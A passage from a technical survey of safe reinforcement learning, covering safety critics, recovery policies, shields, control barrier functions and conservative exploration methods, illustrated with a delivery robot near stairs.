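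To compare a warm-started safeguard with a warm-started policy, Srinivasan and colleagues also pre-trained an ordinary agent on the same easier task and fine-tuned it without a critic. A simulated four-legged robot, pre-trained to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then had to learn to walk at 0.4. While learning, it fell about 5 per cent of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent with the critic failed 1 per cent of the time. A simulated hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it least often with the critic, although the agent without the critic became better at rotating the cube.

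Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning keeps its discounted risk of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are exact and that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent encounters in fine-tuning. The second assumption is particularly awkward because the agent goes online to learn behaviour it has not tried before.

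### Recovery RL

Filtering out risky actions helps only if the policy also proposes safe ones. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a separate recovery policy only to reduce the critic's estimate of risk. This policy takes over when the critic rates a proposed action as too risky. The ordinary policy learns from the outcome as if the robot had taken the action it originally proposed. Otherwise, it might keep proposing the same dangerous action without learning that the action leads to an interruption.

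Both the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded violations before the agent goes online. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these by placing the agent at various points and steering it into the nearest obstacle. For a task where the agent had to lift one block from among several, they guided the gripper to the block and added random noise to its movements when it was close, which made the gripper likely to knock something over. On a real surgical robot, they steered the tip of the arm towards plastic obstacles.

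| Task | Recorded time steps | Steps that broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze, from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 |

On the block-lifting task, the method performed much worse without pre-training on the old records. Switching off the later online updates hurt performance far less, so the agent's own experience added less than the records did. The method still worked well with 1,000 time steps of records instead of 20,000, and deteriorated significantly only below that. If the smaller set had the same proportion of violations as the full set, it contained only about 18.

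Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of completed tasks to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the surgical robot. Those figures mostly measure the benefit of a separate recovery policy, because the rival methods that used a safety critic were given the same recorded violations.

The causes of the remaining violations differed by task. On the block-lifting task, more than 95 per cent occurred when the recovery policy was already in control, so the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy either took over too late or could not escape it. On the surgical robot, which worked from camera images, none occurred under the recovery policy, because the critic had not rated the actions that led to the collisions as risky enough to trigger a recovery.

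### Moving from old records to online training

A safeguard trained on old records can also be too cautious. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, took a policy and critics trained offline and continued training them online with a standard penalty-weight method. In one simulated task, the agent's cost stayed far below the limit but its reward barely improved, and an agent trained from scratch did better. This is partly because offline methods deliberately raise the estimated cost of actions missing from the records. Most recorded actions are safe and have zero cost, so the critic assigns no cost to familiar actions and a high cost to unfamiliar ones, and the agent keeps to the familiar ones.

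Chen and colleagues propose fixing this by retraining the critics on the same records, without the added pessimism, before the agent goes online. They found that the new estimates tended to be too favourable for unfamiliar actions, which they welcome because it encourages exploration. But for an agent training beside a staircase, that exploration would bring back some of the early danger that the warm start is meant to remove.

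The penalty weight also needs a starting value for online training, and offline training does not supply a suitable one. Chen and colleagues adjust the weight quickly with a form of PID control. *RBGA* (2026), a method for training robot hands, starts it at 0.001, so the weight still has to grow through violations. However, the method also trains a separate cost estimator.

Another option is to stop training the safeguard once the agent goes online. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm's ordinary policy on demonstrations of success, a recovery policy on demonstrations of escaping danger, and a predictive model partly on demonstrations of failure. Only the ordinary policy kept learning online. If the model predicted too high a risk of failure within the next few steps, the recovery policy took over. They froze the recovery policy because failure data were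 scarce, and found that this made exploration safer. In three tasks on a real arm, including pushing fragile objects, the method reduced failures that needed human intervention by 73.1 per cent on average and improved performance by 11.3 per cent. Freezing the safeguard keeps later training from undoing it, but also keeps it from learning from the remaining failures, which were still more than a quarter of the original number.

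### Taking safety out of the simulator

An agent can fail in a simulator any number of times without harm, but a real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or a real motor weaker. Engineers commonly respond with *domain randomisation*, which trains the policy across many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this may fail to keep a constraint even when every simulator is close to reality: the policy can leave no margin for error. Suppose the limit allows a 55 per cent chance of entering an unsafe state. In every simulator, the action with the higher reward has exactly that chance and a safer action has a 50 per cent chance, so the agent chooses the first. If both chances are five percentage points higher in reality, the chosen action breaks the limit, while the safer one would have met it.

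The remedy in *SPiDR* is to add a margin wherever the simulators disagree. During training, it runs each action through several simulators and computes v(s, a), the variance of the next states they predict. The agent then trains on the cost

c(s, a) + κ v(s, a),

where κ is a positive number that sets the degree of pessimism. For the delivery robot, simulators with different floors would agree about a slow roll along the corridor but disagree about where a fast robot stops after braking. High speed near the stairs would therefore carry an extra cost, and the robot would learn to slow down earlier.

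As and colleagues tested policies trained only in simulation on a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the limit in the simulator but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines, while those trained with *SPiDR* stayed within it on both. On the four-legged robot, an earlier method designed for uncertain conditions completed only 12 per cent of its trials and fell in the rest, while *SPiDR* completed all of its trials. In simulated tests that varied the number of simulators used, eight were enough to keep *SPiDR* safe.

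The simulators can agree and all be wrong. If none of them includes a wet floor, v will be small exactly where the robot is about to slip. The safety proof excludes such cases by assuming that the real machine behaves much like the range of simulators. One experiment suggests that *SPiDR* can tolerate some departure from this assumption. It was the only method that met the limit when the test version of the race car included effects missing from the training simulator. But the resulting policy no longer learns, and *SPiDR* leaves combining it with online exploration to future work. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* combines the two, using a cautious policy learned from a simulator or old data.

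*SafeLoop* (2026) moves a safeguard, as well as a policy, from a simulator to real robot arms. One component converts camera images into a few measures of risk, and another uses those measures to decide when the robot should return to an earlier safe position. Only the image component needed retraining, on labelled photographs of the real workspace, because the decision component never receives images. Across three household tasks, with 25 attempts at each, hazards fell by about 78 per cent with no loss of success at the tasks. As with *Failure-Aware RL*, a substantial part of the danger remained.

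### Who supplies the failures?

Every safeguard in this section needed examples of danger. Dalal and colleagues used random episodes that ended either at a time limit or at a violation, so collecting the data could itself break the constraint. They point out that industrial plants often have a cautious controller that takes over before real harm occurs, in which case ordinary logs can be informative without containing accidents. Knocking over blocks on purpose also does little harm, but nobody can collect examples of a robot falling on a person that way. Engineers are likely to have fewer real examples of more serious failures.

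Near misses are one substitute for real failures in the training data. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training robots on real hardware, uses a recovery policy trained on 200 demonstrations in which a human operator steered the robot back when it was close to failing. These demonstrations teach the robot how to escape, but they take up a skilled operator's time, and the operator has to know when the robot is close to failure. Labelling mistakes can also take a long time, because a well-trained agent makes few of them and a supervisor has to watch until one happens.

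*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate examples of violations when the existing records contain few or none. The method trains a model of the environment on those records, and a language model helps to turn written knowledge about unsafe states into a cost function. The environment model then generates imaginary episodes that enter the unsafe states. Adding this step to several offline methods reduced violations on simulated tasks. However, the method depends on somebody being able to describe the danger in advance, and on the environment model being accurate in states that the records hardly cover.

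### When the old data do not match

Even a large dataset may contain the wrong examples for training a safeguard. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, their network made more accurate predictions than when they varied the actions, but the safety layer worked less well. An engineer who judges safeguards by their average accuracy on old records could therefore choose the worse one.

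*SafeExplorer* (2026) trained its recovery policies in simulation from random starting positions meant to imitate a learning agent's mistakes. It tested recovery only from face-up positions, although the learning agent could also end up face-down. The paper acknowledges that the situations the agent creates are, if anything, harder than those in the test.

Good performance after the move also does not show that the safeguard still works. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robotic manipulation, warns that a policy can still succeed at a task after a transfer while relying on a safety assumption that no longer holds. The delivery robot might complete hundreds of trips in a new building before it meets a danger that its critic does not recognise. The mismatch can also grow during training, because as the robot becomes faster or more capable, it reaches states that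 are not in the old data.

How much such errors matter depends on the limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared two filters on simulated navigation tasks. One used a neural network's estimates of danger, which were sometimes wrong, and it greatly reduced violations during training. The other checked actions by working out their consequences. It met the paper's conditions for a valid filter, and the agent that used it had no violations.

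## Prior shields: enforcing the constraint with rules that are not learned

If a violation is unacceptable even on the first day of training, the safeguard must work from the start. A *prior shield* does, because engineers build it from written rules and a model of the environment before the agent takes its first action. Unlike a learned safeguard, even a warm-started one, it needs no examples of failure. It applies the same check to every trip the delivery robot makes, however erratic the policy is.

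### Solving a safety game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build a shield automatically. Engineers supply a *specification*, which is a rule about what must never happen, and an *abstraction*, which is a simplified model of what each action could lead to. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The abstraction doesn't need to give probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must allow for every relevant outcome that could happen.

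A program turns the rule and the abstraction into a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment produces the worst outcome the abstraction allows. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can obey the rule forever. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie inside that region.

In a small grid world, one can compute a winning region by hand. The corridor is a row of squares numbered by their distance from the stairs, so that square 0 is the last one before the top step. The robot can only stand still or move towards the stairs at 1, 2 or 3 squares per time step. At each time step it raises its speed by one, keeps it or lowers it by one, and then moves at the new speed. The floor may be wet, so a robot that is still moving may slide one square further.

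The calculation starts with every state on flat ground and removes those in which even braking could cause a fall at once. A robot at speed 2 brakes to speed 1 and travels one or two squares, so squares 0 and 1 are too close. At speed 3 it brakes to speed 2 and travels two or three squares, which rules out squares 0, 1 and 2. The second round removes any state from which braking could lead to a state already removed. From square 4 at speed 3, the robot could slide to square 1 at speed 2, so square 4 is removed at speed 3, and so is square 3 for the same reason. A third round removes nothing, so the calculation ends.

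| Speed | Squares removed in round 1 | Squares removed in round 2 | Winning region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | all squares |
| 1 | none | none | all squares |
| 2 | 0, 1 | none | 2 and above |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 and above |

Suppose the robot is on square 6 at speed 2. Speeding up would take it to square 3 or 2 at speed 3, and both are outside the winning region, so the shield blocks that action. Keeping its speed would take it to square 4 or 3 at speed 2, which the shield allows. The shield intervenes at least two steps before a fall could occur.

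Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. If nobody is drawing water, opening the valve could add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states, and a desktop computer built the shield in less than a second.

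In their simulated driving task, an agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. They also tried replacing the shield with a large penalty in a 9-by-9 grid world containing bombs. The penalised agent broke the rules while learning and never reached the maximum reward, although the shielded agent reached it.

### Control barrier functions

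Dividing the world into squares suits a small problem better than a machine whose position and speed vary continuously. For such machines, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, written h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The shield permits an action only if

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − η) h(x),

where x is the present state, x_next is the state that follows, and η is a number above 0 and at most 1. If h(x) is not negative, then h(x_next) cannot be negative either, so an agent that starts in a safe state stays in one.

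The number η is the share of the remaining safety margin that the agent may use up in one time step. In the corridor with a limit at 9.5 metres, the margin h is the distance left before the limit. When the robot is at 7.5 metres, h is 2. With η at 0.2, h must be at least 1.6 after the next half-second, so the robot may advance at most 0.4 metres, a speed of 0.8 metres per second. If the policy proposes 1 metre per second, the shield reduces it to 0.8, the nearest permitted speed. In the following half-second, the robot may advance only 0.32 metres. After ten steps, h is still at least 2 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.21 metres. With η at 1, the robot could use the whole margin in one step, and the shield would make the same check as Dalal and colleagues' safety layer.

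This choice of h works only if the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose its brakes slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second. At 1 metre per second it needs a full metre to stop, so if it has 0.8 metres left, h is positive but no action can keep the robot within the limit. With a valid barrier function, every state classed as safe has at least one permitted action. Subtracting the stopping distance from the distance left gives such a function for this robot. Its value in the example is −0.2, which correctly marks the state as unsafe, and full braking always keeps the value from decreasing. Nobody has a formula this simple for a humanoid robot or a gripper. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) calls the difficulty of constructing a valid function a well-known drawback of the approach.

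Motors also have limits, and sometimes no available action meets the condition. The method in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) then chooses the action that misses it by the smallest amount, ε. If the shortfall never exceeds ε, h never drops below −ε/η. With η at 0.2, shortfalls of 2 centimetres could accumulate over successive steps and leave the robot 10 centimetres past the limit. In the paper's simulations of balancing a pendulum and following another car, the agents stayed safe throughout learning.

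### Modelling only what matters for safety

Much of what a robot has to learn has nothing to do with danger. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) point out in *AlwaysSafe* that an engineer can mark the stairs on a mobile robot's map without knowing where its deliveries will go. Their algorithm therefore requires a model of only the safety-relevant part of the environment, and the agent learns the rest. The model may merge two states if every action has the same cost in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities.

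Suppose some of the robot's parcels are urgent. Each trip by the short route past the stairs has a cost of 1, and the limit is an average of 0.1 per trip. Urgency affects the reward but not the danger, so the safety model omits it. A policy based on that model alone can meet the limit by taking the short route on a random tenth of trips. This is safe from the first trip but wasteful, because most of the short-route trips may carry ordinary parcels.

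A better policy would use the short route only for urgent parcels. But the robot does not yet know whether these make up 5 or 20 per cent of the total. If it takes the short route for all of them, its average cost could be as high as 0.2, twice the limit. AlwaysSafe calculates the cost under the least favourable model that fits the data so far, and keeps to the cautious policy if that cost is too high. One version of the algorithm then replans with stricter limits until it finds a policy that passes. In this example, it might use the short route for half the urgent parcels, with a worst-case cost of 0.1. As data accumulate and the range narrows, it can use the short route more often.

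Simão and colleagues tested AlwaysSafe on three small problems, averaging each result over 100 runs. Every version kept its expected cost within the limit throughout training. In a grid world with a cliff, an algorithm that assumed the most favourable model broke the limit for hundreds of episodes. The safety model for that problem had to describe all of the agent's movement, because both coordinates affected the cost. In the other two problems the safety model left something out, and only the version with the stricter planning limit reached the best possible reward.

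The guarantee holds with high probability if the safety model is correct, but it covers only the average cost. In the cliff task, the agent incurred cost by walking near the edge, and the limit was 2 per episode.

### A shield without a written specification

Engineers can sometimes simulate a machine but cannot write down what makes it fail. For example, a robot racing over rough ground may flip over for reasons that nobody can put into a formula. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) proposes a shield for such cases, called SAVMPC. It assumes that once the robot is in an unsafe state, no action can get it out. So if the robot can return from a new state to one already known to be safe, the new state must be safe too.

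Before the robot takes an action, SAVMPC tries it in a simulator and then searches for a way back to the robot's current state. The search uses *model predictive control*, which means planning a short sequence of actions ahead, and tests many sequences in the simulator. If one of them ends close enough to that state, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the policy proposes another action, and after a fixed number of failures the robot abandons the trip and starts again.

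Pflueger and Everett compared five methods in two simulated environments, with ten random seeds for each. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal on the far side of a sinkhole. In the second, it balanced a pole on a cart and earned more reward for letting the pole lean towards its limit. Leave No Trace and Reversibility-Aware Control also test safety by whether the agent can go back, but they have to learn to judge this. Only the shield with the true constraint can look up whether a state is unsafe.

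| Method | Navigation: episodes with a violation | Navigation: final reward | Cart-pole: episodes with a violation | Cart-pole: final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 4.6% | 959 | 77.3% | 542 |
| Reversibility-Aware Control | 4.0% | 968 | 35.1% | 539 |
| Leave No Trace | 6.1% | 376 | 58.5% | 120 |
| Shield with the true constraint | 0% | 782 | 0% | 538 |
| SAVMPC | 0% | 843 | 0% | 534 |

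SAVMPC had no violations during training. Its final reward was almost the same as plain PPO's on the cart-pole, but about 12 per cent lower in navigation. The gap between the two shields in navigation is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. SAVMPC abandoned many more trips early in navigation training than it did later. The agent was still inexperienced then, but with the shield its mistakes led to abandoned trips instead of accidents. In a real building, each abandoned trip would still take time, and somebody might have to fetch the robot.

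A separate test measured how often SAVMPC wrongly rejected safe actions. An agent moved at random among fifteen obstacles for 300,000 episodes of ten steps each. SAVMPC wrongly rejected 264,064 safe actions when it had to find a way back to within 0.075 units of the starting point, and 27,974 when the tolerance was 0.15. It approved no unsafe actions at either tolerance, but Pflueger and Everett warn that a looser tolerance makes such approvals more likely.

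The assumption that failure is permanent also limits where the method applies. A robot that runs over someone's foot can back up to where it was, so SAVMPC will allow the action unless the simulator ends the episode when it happens. SAVMPC also blocks harmless actions that cannot be undone, which is the objection Ray and colleagues raised to reversibility tests.

### Errors in the model

In these experiments, SAVMPC's simulator matched the environment exactly. Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, object that shields of this sort need detailed knowledge of how a system behaves, which engineers often lack early in learning. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that this requirement is the main weakness of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable because, if the safety of an action depends on the situation, something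 has to specify which actions are safe in which situations.

If the engineers in the grid world example had assumed that the floor was always dry, the winning region at speed 3 would begin at square 3 instead of square 5. The shield would therefore let the robot reach square 3 at speed 3, because on a dry floor it could brake to square 1 and then to square 0. If the floor is wet and the robot slides to square 0 at speed 2, even full braking sends it down the stairs. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield permits every action after such a slide, because the agent automatically wins the game once the environment does something the abstraction rules out. Their proof of safety covers only environments that behave as the abstraction allows.

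Engineers can protect a barrier function against a limited amount of error by adding a margin, c, and requiring that

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − η) h(x).

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) shows that the original condition still holds if the true h falls short of its predicted value by no more than c. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will have 1.6 metres left after its next move, but it slides and has only 1.45. The margin c must be at least 0.15 to cover this error. The shortfall can't be measured until the robot has moved, so before the first action the engineers have to choose c from what they already know about the floor.

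A large margin can make the task impossible. With c and η both at 0.2, a robot standing still meets the condition only if h is at least c/η, which is 1 metre. If its model is accurate, the robot will never get closer to the limit than that, so it could not deliver to a door half a metre from the limit, however slowly it moved. Raising η to 0.5 would let it get as close as 0.4 metres, but also approach the limit faster. Better knowledge of the floor would allow a smaller margin, and some methods shrink it as they collect data.

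### Errors in the specification

A shield can perfectly enforce rules that fail to prevent harm. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car's shield could enforce lanes, red lights and speed limits, leaving subtler matters such as smooth driving to the learning algorithm. This division works when the subtler matters affect only comfort. But a car can obey all three rules and still scare a cyclist off the road, and it would be hard to write a rule against this in terms of positions and speeds.

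Such errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. If engineers count violations using the same specification that the shield enforces, the count will be zero even if the robot causes harm that the specification doesn't cover. To detect that harm, they need another source of information, such as complaints or a person watching.

When engineers cannot list the harmful actions, they can sometimes block a whole channel through which the agent could cause harm, for example by cutting a training run off from the network. This requires less foresight than listing forbidden actions, but it also prevents every harmless use of that channel.

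### Which action should the agent learn from?

Some shields give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. Others let it propose any action and replace unsafe proposals, so the designer must decide which action to credit with the outcome. Suppose the robot is on square 4 at speed 2 and proposes to keep its speed. The shield makes it brake, and the robot then delivers its parcel for ten points. If the learning algorithm credits those points to keeping speed, the agent learns to favour driving fast towards the stairs.

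To learn what its actions do, the agent must be trained on the action it carried out, which here was braking. Dawood and colleagues do this in their own method, which uses a learned component to scale down risky actions. The agent stores and learns from only the scaled action, because that action produced the reward and the next state. The researchers add that this suits *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose.

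But the agent may then keep proposing the rejected action. Recovery RL avoids this problem by crediting the outcome to the proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues consider also updating the rejected action, either with a penalty or with the reward that its replacement earned. The second option makes sense while the shield is in place, because proposing to keep speed on square 4 then leads to a safe stop. Without the shield, the same proposal could lead to a fall. Even the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases.

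### Removing the shield

Keeping the shield on permanently is simplest, but not always practical. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a humanoid robot has little computing power to spare for checking every action, and that its sensors give a noisy picture of its own state. If engineers want to remove the shield later, the agent has to learn about dangers that the shield has kept it from experiencing.

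*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) solves this with an *imaginary cost*. Whenever the shield corrects an action, a simulator computes what the proposed action would have done, and the agent is penalised by the difference in danger between the two outcomes. If the proposed action would have left the delivery robot 0.3 metres past the limit, and the corrected one leaves it 0.1 metres short, the imaginary cost is 0.4. The agent learns to keep this cost at zero by proposing actions that need no correction.

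Sun and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals among hazards and obstacles, and recorded no violations during training in their main comparisons. After each round of training, they also ran the policy for 10,000 steps without the shield, and its average cost was close to zero. The shield had to correct the policy less and less often as training progressed. An agent trained with the same shield but no imaginary cost continued to depend on the shield. Penalizing the agent for the size of each correction worked less well than penalizing it for the danger avoided, since a small change of direction can prevent a serious collision. These results assume an accurate simulator, and a near-zero cost is still weaker than the shield's guarantee.

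*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves safety guarantees both for training with its intervention mechanism and for using the final policy without it. In the paper's experiments, the agent violated its constraints far less often during training than agents trained with standard methods.

Yang, Werner and colleagues combine a barrier-function shield with a reward that discourages the policy from needing it. They trained a humanoid robot this way in simulation, and the real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a shield. Because the shield operates only in the simulator, nothing would check the robot's actions if it went on learning in a real building.

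## Conservative starts: assuming danger until the data show otherwise

Engineers can build a prior shield only if they can write down the rules and model the machine. If they can't, they can still decide what the agent assumes about actions it has never tried. An ordinary safety critic trained on trips without accidents rates everything as safe. A *conservative start* instead treats an action as dangerous until there is evidence that it isn't.

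The argument for starting conservatively is that wrongly assuming safety can do much more harm than wrongly assuming danger. If the delivery robot treats the whole landing as dangerous, it takes the long way round and a parcel arrives late, but if it wrongly treats the edge as safe, it may fall on somebody. An untrained agent will be wrong about many things, but the designer can make it err towards caution. Pessimistic estimates make the agent most cautious when it has the least data, so its early mistakes reduce reward rather than safety. R-max, an exploration method, does the opposite by treating little-known states as the best possible.

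Pessimistic mistakes are harder to correct, however. An agent soon discovers that it was wrong to trust an action, perhaps by having an accident, but it may avoid a safe action forever because it never collects evidence about it. A conservative start therefore needs some way to establish that an action is safe before the agent takes it.

### Enlarging a known-safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, describe an algorithm called SafeOpt that infers the safety of an untried option from similar options. Each option x has an unknown score f(x), which the agent can measure only with some noise, and every option it tries must score at least h. The agent starts with a small *seed set* of options that somebody already knows to be safe. It also has a number L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance between two options.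 An untried option x′ joins the safe set if, for some x already in the set,

ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is a cautious estimate of f(x), the lower end of a confidence interval.

Suppose the delivery robot is choosing a cruising speed, and the score is how far from the stairs it stops after braking at a marked point. It must always stop at least 0.5 metres away. The engineers know that 0.5 metres per second is safe, and that each extra metre per second brings the stopping point at most 4 metres closer. After a few runs at 0.5 metres per second, the robot is confident that it will stop at least 1.3 metres away at that speed. Going at 0.7 would reduce that clearance by at most 0.8 metres, leaving at least 0.5, so every speed up to 0.7 is added to the safe set. If runs at 0.7 then show a clearance of at least 1.1 metres, the set grows to 0.85, and if runs at 0.85 show at least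 0.9 metres, it grows to 0.95. The steps get shorter as the robot approaches the limit.

At each step, SafeOpt considers the safe options that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one with the widest confidence interval. In the original problem, it maximises the same score that it must keep above h. Sui and colleagues tested the algorithm on film recommendations, where it must never suggest something the user strongly dislikes, and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting could hurt the patient.

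SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with high probability, it tries only safe options and eventually finds one within a chosen margin of the best option it can reach safely. Halving that margin at least quadruples the number of trials the proof requires. The best reachable option may be much worse than the best overall. If a patient would respond best to a setting on the far side of a range of painful ones, SafeOpt will never find it, and neither will any other method that refuses to cross that range, unless it has further information.

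Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions about f, since the agent would not know where to begin. Their guarantee holds only if those assumptions are true. If the floor is more slippery than the engineers believed and the true L is 10, the first run at 0.7 metres per second could carry the robot 0.7 metres over the edge. SafeOpt also treats each choice as separate, whereas a robot's action changes the state in which it must act next. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* adds that methods of this family have worked on real machines but can adjust only a few parameters at a time, far too few for a neural network.

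### Critics that overestimate danger

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same pessimism to neural networks by training a safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure. The agent has no list of dangerous states and no fallback policy, only a signal that a catastrophic failure has just occurred.

The critic learns from recorded experience in the usual way, but its training objective has an extra term,

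α × (average estimate for recorded actions − average estimate for the current policy's actions),

where α is a positive number that sets the strength of the pessimism. Training makes this term as small as possible, so it pushes estimates down for actions in the records and up for actions that the policy would choose now. In a single state, with a table of estimates instead of a network, each estimate settles at

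risk according to the data + α × (share of the policy's choices / share of the records − 1).

Suppose α is 0.05 and, at one spot, the robot turned towards the stairs in 10 per cent of its recorded visits and braked in the other 90 per cent. Its latest policy would turn 40 per cent of the time and brake 60 per cent. The critic then adds 0.05 × (40/10 − 1) = 0.15 to its risk estimate for turning and subtracts about 0.02 from its estimate for braking. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the critic overestimates the risk by 0.05. An action the policy has recently come to favour therefore gets a high risk estimate, which falls as the robot tries the action more often.

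Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In theory, an action should also pass a threshold of

(1 − γ) × (χ − recent failures per episode),

where χ is the largest acceptable probability of failure. Every failure tightens the threshold. The algorithm starts as if the agent had been failing at exactly the permitted rate, so the threshold in the first batch of episodes is zero.

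Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much each update can change the policy. The critic's estimates come from states that the old policy visited, and a very different policy might go somewhere else. They prove that, with high probability, the new policy's probability of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γA/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error from estimating the failure rate on a limited number of episodes, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ is the limit on the policy change, and A is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. Pessimism helps because a larger Δ lowers the bound, but the proof may need a lot of it. With γ at 0.99, and δ and A both at 0.01, the last term is about 14, so the formula gives no useful bound on a probability unless Δ is at least about 0.14.

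In simulated navigation, block-pushing and walking, the method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier methods and earned similar or better rewards. Two of the earlier methods also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training. One of them used an ensemble, a group of critics whose disagreement indicates uncertainty.

Yet Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw "quite a few failures" when they set χ to zero. They attribute these mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which their theory does not precisely account for. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. The extra training term may be part of the reason. At the start, nearly all the records come from the current policy, so the term's upward and downward pushes largely cancel and the critic is hardly pessimistic. The researchers accept that an agent whose only information is a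 failure signal must fail a few times. For the walking robot, they started with a controller that could already stand.

*SHAPO* applies pessimism to the policy instead of the critic. It hedges each policy update against errors in the policy's parameters, which are least certain where the agent has little data. In its experiments, this improved safe exploration more than applying the same method to the critic did.

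### High penalties and tight limits

Simpler methods change a starting value instead of the critic. In the earlier example, the penalty weight λ started at zero, so the delivery robot made 1,000 trips past the stairs before the penalty deterred it. If λ starts at 3, the robot takes the long way round from the first trip. Each batch of 100 trips without cost lowers λ by 0.05, so the robot first tries the stairs in batch 32. Over 10,000 trips, its average cost is 3.6, within the limit of 5, compared with 6.6 when λ started at zero. The average reward drops from 29.9 to 25.4 points per trip.

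This solves only part of the problem. After batch 31, the robot returns to the old cycle, in which every fourth batch is four times over the limit. A high weight also depends on the cost estimate, as a barrier does. If a new critic gives the stairs a cost of zero, even a weight of 1,000 adds no penalty.

Another option is to begin with a low limit and raise it, as Sootla and colleagues did on the pendulum. They suggest this made the initial burst of violations smaller because the agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, and does so with fewer violations under a tight limit.

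A running count of its remaining cost allowance lets the agent learn not to combine routes that are safe separately but break the limit together. Suppose two routes through the building cross halfway, and each stays within the cost limit. One incurs its cost before the crossing and the other after it. A robot that switches from the first route to the second at the crossing incurs both costs and breaks the limit. Without the count, the robot's state at the crossing is the same whichever way it came, so it cannot learn to avoid the switch.

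Sootla and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting the limit. One is a controller that raises the limit when measured cost is below a planned value and lowers it when cost is above. The other learns from experience whether to raise, keep or lower the limit. The controller did better on the pendulum, but an engineer has to plan its schedule. On a set of harder navigation tasks, they raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. This generally lowered the cost rate over training compared with the same algorithm at a fixed limit, with similar rewards. It also needed more training data, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies, one for each limit.

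Schedules that start with a low limit work only if the agent can do the task at every limit in the schedule. In Shperberg and colleagues' river crossing, the agent needed its whole allowance to get across, so a lower starting limit would have made the task impossible.

### Switching to a fallback policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (January 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that is pessimistic about danger at first but can learn that the danger is smaller than it assumed. SOOPER needs a fallback policy, which may come from a simulator or old data. As the agent collects experience, SOOPER trains a model of the environment made up of several neural networks. The model is uncertain where the networks disagree, and σ measures the size of the disagreement.

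At each time step t, the agent's policy proposes an action a. SOOPER then calculates

Φ = cost so far + γ^t Q(s, a),

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes action a and then follows the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. To make the estimate pessimistic, SOOPER adds κσ to the predicted cost of every future step, where κ sets the degree of pessimism. If Φ is below the limit d, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

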